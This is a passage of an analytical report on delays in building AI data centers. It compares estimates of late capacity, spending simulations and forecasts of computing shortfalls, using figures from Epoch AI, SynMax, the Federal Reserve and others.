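The cost side of this comparison still rests mostly on assumptions. None of the companies behind New Carlisle, Colossus 2 or Abilene appears to have published an audited final cost next to its original budget. The $32 billion for Abilene is Epoch AI's estimate. Company accounts are of limited help because $660 billion of hyperscalers' $970 billion in lease commitments is not on their balance sheets, according to a finding by the rating agency Moody's that Van Nieuwerburgh cites.

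Saline may eventually provide one of the first proper tests, since it has a $16 billion figure from a known date and a completion date of January 2028. But its developers sold the bonds privately to large institutions, so the final accounts may never become public.

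## From single sites to total computing capacity

Utilities, chipmakers and people who forecast AI progress care more about the total capacity of all campuses than about when any one of them opens. That total can stay close to plan even when many sites are late. In September 2025, the data supplier IIR Energy listed 168 projects, totalling 11 GW, due to open by the end of June 2026. SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* reports that only 5.5 GW of this opened on time. But about 10 GW opened overall, because projects added to the list after September supplied another 5.3 GW.

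The near match between 11 GW and 10 GW is partly luck. The additions didn't all replace late projects, and some were probably under construction before IIR knew about them. SynMax was also testing its own product and relied on reported opening dates. IIR had wrongly listed two buildings at Vineland as operating, so the 10 GW may include some buildings that weren't in use.

### Spare sites and shared shortages

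Builders expect some sites to fail. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe hyperscalers that keep land in several places and quietly drop sites that run into trouble. Developers often announce many projects at once to see which gets permits and power first, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed this year* (2026). A company can also send its chips to another building or rent someone else's, as Google did at Colossus 2.

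Suppose a company needs ten new data centers this year, each site has a 60% chance of opening on time, and delays are independent. If the company starts only ten, it has a 0.6% chance of opening all of them on time (0.6^10). If it starts 20, on average eight will be late, but it has an 87% chance of opening at least the ten it needs on time.

Spare sites help much less when delays share a cause. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a transformer shortage, and each site has a 40% chance of opening on time with the shortage and an 80% chance without it. Each site's overall chance is still 60%, but the company's chance of opening at least ten of its 20 sites on time falls from 87% to 62%. If the shortage happens, the chance is 24%.

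A year's total also includes projects delayed from the year before. Suppose builders plan to open 5 GW in one year and 10 GW in the next, spread evenly through each year, and every project is six months late. Half of the second year's 10 GW moves into the third year, but 2.5 GW planned for the first year opens in the second. The second year's total is 7.5 GW, which is 25% below plan even though half the capacity due that year missed it.

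### Four estimates of delay in 2026

The published estimates for 2026 seem to contradict one another. Sightline Climate (2026), a company that sells data on energy projects, predicted that 30–50% of the capacity due in 2026 would not arrive that year. According to Tom's Hardware, SynMax told the *Financial Times* that about 40% of projects were likely to be more than three months late. Ansar and colleagues concluded that only 35–50% of announced capacity was arriving on time. Yet SemiAnalysis had barely changed its forecast for the end of the year.

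| Estimate | What it covers | What "late" means | Who paid for the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline Climate: 30–50% late | At least 16 GW worldwide, in about 140 projects above 50 MW | Not open by the end of 2026 | Subscribers, including utilities and energy companies |
| SynMax, in Tom's Hardware: about 40% late | US data centers due in 2026 | More than three months behind the projected date | SynMax, which sells satellite monitoring |
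| Ansar and colleagues: 35–50% on time | Announced capacity in several regions, mostly in 2024 | Not supplied with power by the original date | Marex, a commodities broker |
| Knuhtsen and colleagues: forecast changed by about 1% | Hyperscalers' own data centers in North America | A change over six months in SemiAnalysis's own forecast for the end of 2026 | Subscribers, including investors and technology companies |

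Sightline's range is a judgment rather than a calculation. In February 2026, only about 5 GW of the 16 GW was under construction, and the other 11 GW showed no visible progress. If building takes 12 to 18 months, almost none of that 11 GW, which is 69% of the total, is likely to be finished in 2026. Wang (2026), in *Data center outlook*, relied more on the record for 2025, when 26% of expected capacity slipped and another 10% of projects pushed back their dates. Latitude Media describes the 26% as a share of 110 projects, not of capacity, so it isn't clear which Sightline measured.

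Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that Sightline's count of capacity under construction is far too low. They say the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than 5 GW for themselves, and that Sightline probably tracks mainly large, publicly announced projects, which are the most likely to be delayed. SynMax's forecast of at least 14 GW of new US capacity in 2026 supports their argument that the count is too low, since most of that capacity must have been under construction by February.

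News reports made the estimate sound worse than it was. After Bloomberg used Sightline's US figures in April, other outlets wrote that half of the year's data centers were delayed or cancelled. But Sightline had recorded only nine cancellations, according to Axios, and its forecast still implied growth. A record of nearly 6 GW opened worldwide in 2025. If half of the 16 GW due in 2026 opened on time, 8 GW would be added, a third more than the year before.

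The estimate by Ansar and colleagues has the weakest support. Their table gives delivery rates of 38% for Asia-Pacific, 52% and 70% for two measures of Europe, and 58% for North America, so three of the four are above their 35–50% range. Three of the rates also rest on mismatched comparisons. The North American rate divides the capacity added in 2024 by the amount under construction, some of which wasn't due that year. The 52% for Europe divides nine months of deliveries by a twelve-month forecast, and at the same pace the full year would have reached 70%. The Asia-Pacific rate compares 2024 deliveries with the average annual growth forecast up to 2030, although growth may well start below that average.

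The paper also cites Sightline's estimate, so the two aren't independent. The university's press release, Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026), mistakenly gives the on-time share as the late share. If 35–50% of capacity is on time, 50–65% is late.

Sightline and SemiAnalysis can both be right. Suppose developers announce 20 GW for a year. Experienced builders finish 9 GW of their 10 GW on time, and new developers finish 2 GW of theirs. Someone who compares these results with the announcements will find that 45% of the capacity is late, but a forecaster who expected 11 GW will have nothing to revise. Knuhtsen and colleagues discount announcements in a similar way, by leaving out unlikely projects or assuming that they will open in 2028 or later.

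In SynMax's test on the 168 projects, which is the closest thing to an actual result, half of the capacity was late. That share is at the top of Sightline's range and at the edge of Ansar and colleagues' range. Half is a good starting estimate for the share of listed capacity that will miss its announced dates, but a poor one for the shortfall in total capacity.

### How much will open in 2026

Forecasts of the 2026 total still differ widely. SynMax's *2026 Won't Deliver 21 GW of Data Centers. It Will Deliver 14–16*, from July, attributes the higher forecast to both SemiAnalysis and IIR. SynMax had found no land clearing for about 2 GW of the 21 GW, and it thought several more gigawatts would probably open later than that forecast required.

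The completions up to June fit SynMax's lower figure better. If the 10 GW opened evenly between early September and the end of June, about 6 GW opened in the first half of 2026. Reaching 14–16 GW for the year would then take another 8–10 GW in the second half, and 21 GW would take another 15 GW. The comparison is rough because SemiAnalysis may define capacity or an opening differently.

SynMax says it has forecast 14–16 GW since January. But its *Paper GWs vs. Real Progress*, from early 2026, said only that the year would fall at least 4 GW short of a 22.6 GW target, which allowed for up to 18.6 GW.

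SynMax also wrote in July that projects already under construction were advancing on schedule, and that the delays came before land clearing. This is hard to reconcile with its April finding that about 40% of projects were likely to be more than three months late. Both could be true if SynMax measured delays against its own predicted dates in July and against the companies' dates in April.

### Announced and delivered capacity

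Developers announce capacity much faster than they build it. They disclosed 36 GW of new US projects in the first three months of 2026, or about 12 GW a month, according to Wood Mackenzie's *US data center pipeline* (2026). SynMax's count of openings comes to roughly 1 GW a month. Knuhtsen and colleagues put requests for grid connections by large US electricity users at more than 500 GW in December 2025 and more than 1,000 GW six months later. Faster construction could not plausibly close a gap that large, so most of these projects will have to be scaled down, delayed or cancelled.

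Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) predicts that developers will build half of the proposed data centers above 100 MW, and that half of those built will reach their planned power. Multiplying the two shares gives 25% of planned power in use, but this leaves out any power used by the built sites that fall short of their plans. If those sites reached 60% of their planned power on average, the total would be 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 40%, assuming the sites are of similar size.

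In early 2026, SynMax found no land clearing at 79% of the projects due in 2027. It suspected that some companies were using 2027 as a placeholder because it was close enough to look ambitious but far enough away to avoid immediate scrutiny. In June, SynMax reported that developers had deferred about 4.5 GW to late 2027. Half of the projects originally due in the last quarter of 2025 had cleared their land by June 2024, about 18 months ahead, but many of those due in late 2027 had not done so at the same stage.

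By July 2026, SynMax had seen land clearing for just under 35 GW of projects due between 2025 and 2027, and it treats that figure as an upper limit on what can open by the end of 2027. The limit isn't firm. xAI took at most 16 months to bring Colossus 2 to a gigawatt, so a few fast builders could clear land in the second half of 2026 and still open in 2027.

Despite the delays, data center capacity could double from 37 GW by the end of 2027, according to SynMax's *Vulcan Monthly Update*. But data centers rarely draw their full capacity, which matters for utilities. Epoch AI put the facility capacity of the 99 AI data centers it tracked at 20.4 GW and says that average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity, which would be about 12 to 16 GW for those sites.

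### The Federal Reserve's simulation

The Federal Reserve Board researchers whose building times and abandonment rates helped to choose a reference class also used them to forecast total spending. Brandsaas and colleagues took every US data center project that was planned or under construction in Dodge's records in September 2025. The recorded values mostly include computing equipment as well as buildings. The team then ran 1,000 simulations, each with four steps:

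1. Draw an abandonment rate close to 33%, an average wait of about 11 months between plan and construction, and the two numbers in the formula for construction time.
2. Decide at random which planned projects their developers abandon.
3. Give each remaining project a start date and a construction time, and spread its cost evenly over the months of construction.
4. Add up the spending on all projects under construction in each month.

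A $10 billion campus that is not randomly selected for abandonment adds about $415 million a month, or $5 billion a year, to the total during the 24 months of construction that the formula gives.

Averaged across the simulations, annual spending rose from about $60 billion at the end of 2024 to $180 billion at the end of 2025 and $370 billion in the second quarter of 2026. In 90% of the simulations, the last figure was between about $240 billion and $450 billion.

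Most of that spread comes from a few giant projects. If developers plan 1,000 data centers worth $100 million each, about 670 will survive, and the total value built will usually be within $3 billion of $67 billion. If they plan a single $100 billion project, the average is also $67 billion, but either the whole project is built or none of it is. The standard deviation is then $47 billion, about 32 times the $1.5 billion for the 1,000 smaller projects.

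The real list contains both kinds of project, and its outliers include Stargate. The simulated totals therefore have two peaks, a larger one from runs in which the giant projects survive and a smaller one from runs in which developers abandon them. The median is above the mean because the giant projects survive in about two-thirds of the runs.

The simulation treats each giant project as all or nothing, which probably exaggerates the risk of losing one completely. Stargate, for example, consists of several campuses, and its partners can cancel one or delay a phase while continuing with the rest. If investors lost confidence in AI, developers would abandon many projects at once, but the simulation treats each abandonment as independent and so understates this risk. Brandsaas and colleagues calculate that raising the abandonment rate from 33% to 45%, the top of its historical range, would reduce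 average spending by about 18%.

The model covers delay in less detail than abandonment. The wait between plan and construction has a standard deviation of about 15 months across projects, but each simulation applies a single average wait to all planned projects, and that average has a standard deviation of only half a month. The model therefore leaves out the chance that one giant project will start a year late. Average spending was forecast to grow by about $95 billion a quarter in early 2026, so if every project slipped by three months, the forecast for the second quarter would fall from $370 billion to about $275 billion.

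### Checking the $370 billion

US statistics have no single category for data center investment, so any check of the simulation is rough. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI data centers, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026. With GDP at about $31 trillion, that is roughly $430 billion a year. The simulation's average for that quarter should be about $275 billion, halfway between its figures for the quarters before and after.

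At least part of the difference comes from the definitions. Brandsaas and colleagues subtract the normal trend in computer purchases, such as office laptops, while Epoch's figure appears to include spending that would have happened without the AI boom. Epoch puts the share before the boom at 0.7% of GDP, so the increase alone is about $220 billion a year. The simulation's $275 billion lies between that increase and the full $430 billion.

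Companies' plans also suggest that the $370 billion forecast wasn't too high. Ansar and colleagues list planned spending for 2026 of about $200 billion by Amazon's cloud business, $180 billion by Google and $100 billion by Microsoft. Some of that $480 billion will go to other countries or other purposes, but the list also leaves out Meta, Oracle and xAI. The forecast therefore looks plausible, though these figures differ in what they measure or the period they cover.

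A spending forecast can be accurate even when many campuses are late, because the owner of a late campus may already have paid for its chips and buildings. Those payments count as investment whether or not anyone can use the computers.

### From delay to computing power

Epoch AI found that the record for IT power at a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If every campus opens late by the same number of months, the shortfall on any given date is:

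Shortfall = 1 − 2^(−delay ÷ doubling time)

For a six-month delay, the shortfall is 1 − 2^(−0.6), or 34%. It is larger for computing capacity, because the record there has doubled every seven months.

| Delay | Shortfall in power (doubling every 10 months) | Shortfall in computing (doubling every 7 months) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 19% | 26% |
| 6 months | 34% | 45% |
| 12 months | 56% | 70% |

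Computing capacity grows faster than power because newer chips do more calculations per watt. The two doubling times imply that calculations per watt improve by about 40% a year. The 45% shortfall applies if a late campus opens with the chips its owner had planned. If the owner can install the newest chips instead, the campus gets more computing from the same power, and the shortfall is closer to 34%. Changing the chips may cause a further delay if the cooling or power equipment has to change too.

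The trend in computing capacity is uncertain because it is based on about ten records, set by only five data centers. Epoch AI varied the estimated size and opening date of each site in 1,000 simulations and got growth rates from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year. At those rates, a six-month delay would reduce computing capacity by 34% to 56%.

### When the shortfall is smaller

These percentages measure the shortfall against a plan in which every campus opens on time. The trend already includes delays, because Epoch AI fitted it to actual openings, many of which were late. Delays slow growth only while they are getting longer. If campuses have usually been six months late and stay six months late, the record will keep doubling at the same rate.

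The largest site is also a small part of the world's computing power. At the end of March 2026, the sites Epoch AI tracked had 5.2 million H100-equivalents (computing power measured in Nvidia H100 chips). Companies had bought 20.2 million by the end of 2025, so the tracked sites held about a quarter of the total. Epoch had raised its coverage to an estimated 44% by September. A delay at the largest campus matters most to a company that wants to train one model on the whole site, because a company that runs finished models for customers can spread the work over many smaller sites.

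Chip supply may limit computing power more than buildings do. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's research, gives a doubling time of six to eight months for the world total, based on company accounts and chip sales. The estimate counts chips that companies have bought, some of which could be uninstalled because their building isn't ready.

SynMax's *Placing the Bust* argues that power, buildings and chips won't all arrive together. If so, the scarcest of the three limits total computing capacity. Suppose builders plan 15 GW of data centers for a year in which chipmakers can supply chips for only 10 GW. If builders finish 12 GW, the 3 GW shortfall doesn't reduce computing capacity, because there are no chips to fill it. If they finish 8 GW, they are 7 GW behind plan, but computing capacity is only 2 GW lower than the chip supply would allow.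 The example assumes that companies can move chips to whichever buildings are ready.

SynMax's *You Asked for Our Recipe. Here It Is* says that chips were the tighter limit in 2026 because of a shortage of advanced packaging, the stage at which manufacturers join processors and memory into one unit. Spare sites can't solve this shortage, since every buyer depends on the same few factories. If SynMax is right, late buildings also did less harm to AI development in 2026 than the number of delays suggests. But its evidence is thin, and tents at Meta's Prometheus campus sat idle in August for lack of gas turbines.

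Delays reduce total capacity more when they affect the power supply of many big sites at once, because moving chips doesn't help if no building has spare electricity. Delays can also change which company leads. If one company's largest campus is a year late and its rivals' campuses are on time, that company's shortfall could be close to the 70% in the table while the world total barely changes.

### Forecasts of slower growth

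In June 2026, Epoch AI forecast that the computing capacity of the largest AI data center would grow slowly for more than a year. It expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, and no site to be meaningfully larger until the second half of 2027. It expected Google's Goodnight campus to reach 2 million in October 2027, about half the trend value for that date.

Epoch expected growth to return to trend around the end of 2027, when two much larger sites were due to open. QTS's Cedar Rapids campus would have 3.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2027, and Meta's Hyperion would have 3.7 million in January 2028. The trend line for that January is about 5.3 million, so Hyperion would still be about 30% below trend, or almost four months behind, and close to the bottom of the trend's 90% prediction interval.

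This recovery depends on very few sites. If Cedar Rapids and Hyperion each slipped by six months, the record would stay at about 2 million until May 2028, when the trend predicts almost 8 million. An unannounced campus could fill part of the gap, but Epoch reviewed the known candidates and thought the record was unlikely to grow faster than the trend before the end of 2028.

Epoch's September forecast for power also shows a slowdown. The largest site's IT power rises from 946 MW at Colossus 2 in June 2026 to 2,263 MW at Microsoft's Wisconsin campus in May 2028. Even if every site opens on its forecast date, that means doubling about every 18 months instead of every ten. At the earlier rate, the largest site would pass 4.6 GW by May 2028. The near-term forecast may already be too low. It had Colossus 2 staying at 946 MW until February 2027, but by late November 2026, Epoch put the site at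 1,246 MW.

Brandsaas and colleagues estimate how spending could change if developers also announce fewer projects. If new plans continue at their pace from 2024 to September 2025, annual spending rises from $464 billion at the end of 2026 to $612 billion a year later. If new plans fall to a quarter of that pace, spending falls from $413 billion to $357 billion over the same period. Total capacity would still grow, because even $357 billion a year pays for many new data centers. The gap between the two estimates for late 2027 is much larger than the effect of a three-month delay, so by then the number of new projects may matter more than delays to current ones.

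None of these forecasts estimates how much later a given AI system would arrive. Developers short of computing power can use their existing chips more efficiently or run fewer experiments, so a 34% shortfall in power doesn't mean 34% less progress. But if a single training run needs a whole new campus, and that campus opens six months late, the run also starts six months late unless another site is large enough.
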